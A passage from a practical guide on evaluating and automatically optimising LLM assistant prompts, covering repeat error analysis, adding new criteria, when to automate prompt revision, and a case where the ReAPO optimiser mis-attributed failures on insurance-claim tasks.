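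*AI Evals* points out that an automatic optimiser can reduce known failures but cannot discover new ones. The guide recommends a new round of error analysis after a significant change, and this round should cover at least 100 fresh traces. The old requests are still useful for reruns, and the written rulings on borderline cases still apply. The old failure counts and the judge's measured error rates describe the previous version and may no longer be accurate.

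New failures should lead to new criteria as well as new labels. *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents* tested this with agents that extract data from scientific documents. Adding criteria for recurring failures during optimisation raised the two reported scores by about 2.4 points each, compared with keeping the original criteria. The shop could add the criterion "every rule in a refusal must appear in the policy". It can also drop checks that always pass, particularly expensive ones, unless a missed failure would do serious harm.

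### When to automate

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise against automating prompt revision early in a product's life. They argue that writing a prompt forces a team to work out what it wants, and that a team which delegates this too soon may never fully understand its own requirements. They also warn that tuning a judge early can hide bad labels and missing context, and the same is true of tuning the assistant's own prompt. If a labeller has failed correct refusals of refunds because the customers were angry, an optimiser may rewrite the prompt so that the assistant gives refunds to angry customers. A person reading the same traces would be more likely to question the labels.

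They suggest automating only part of the work in the early stage, with a language model proposing edits based on the labeller's notes and a person reviewing each one. Once the team has good evaluators, full automation can help with the remaining failures. The large gains on the business tasks are consistent with this advice, because those tasks already had reference answers or defined checks to optimise against.

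An optimiser that lacks context can wrongly attribute failures to the prompt, as ReAPO did on insurance claims. The software required the agent to submit its answer through a tool, but ReAPO had no information about that requirement. In several runs it added an instruction to return the answer as text, so some runs never finished properly, and later revisions kept the mistaken instruction. Dumitrescu and colleagues then changed the software to force a proper submission, which raised the test score from 80.2% to 94.4% with the same prompt.
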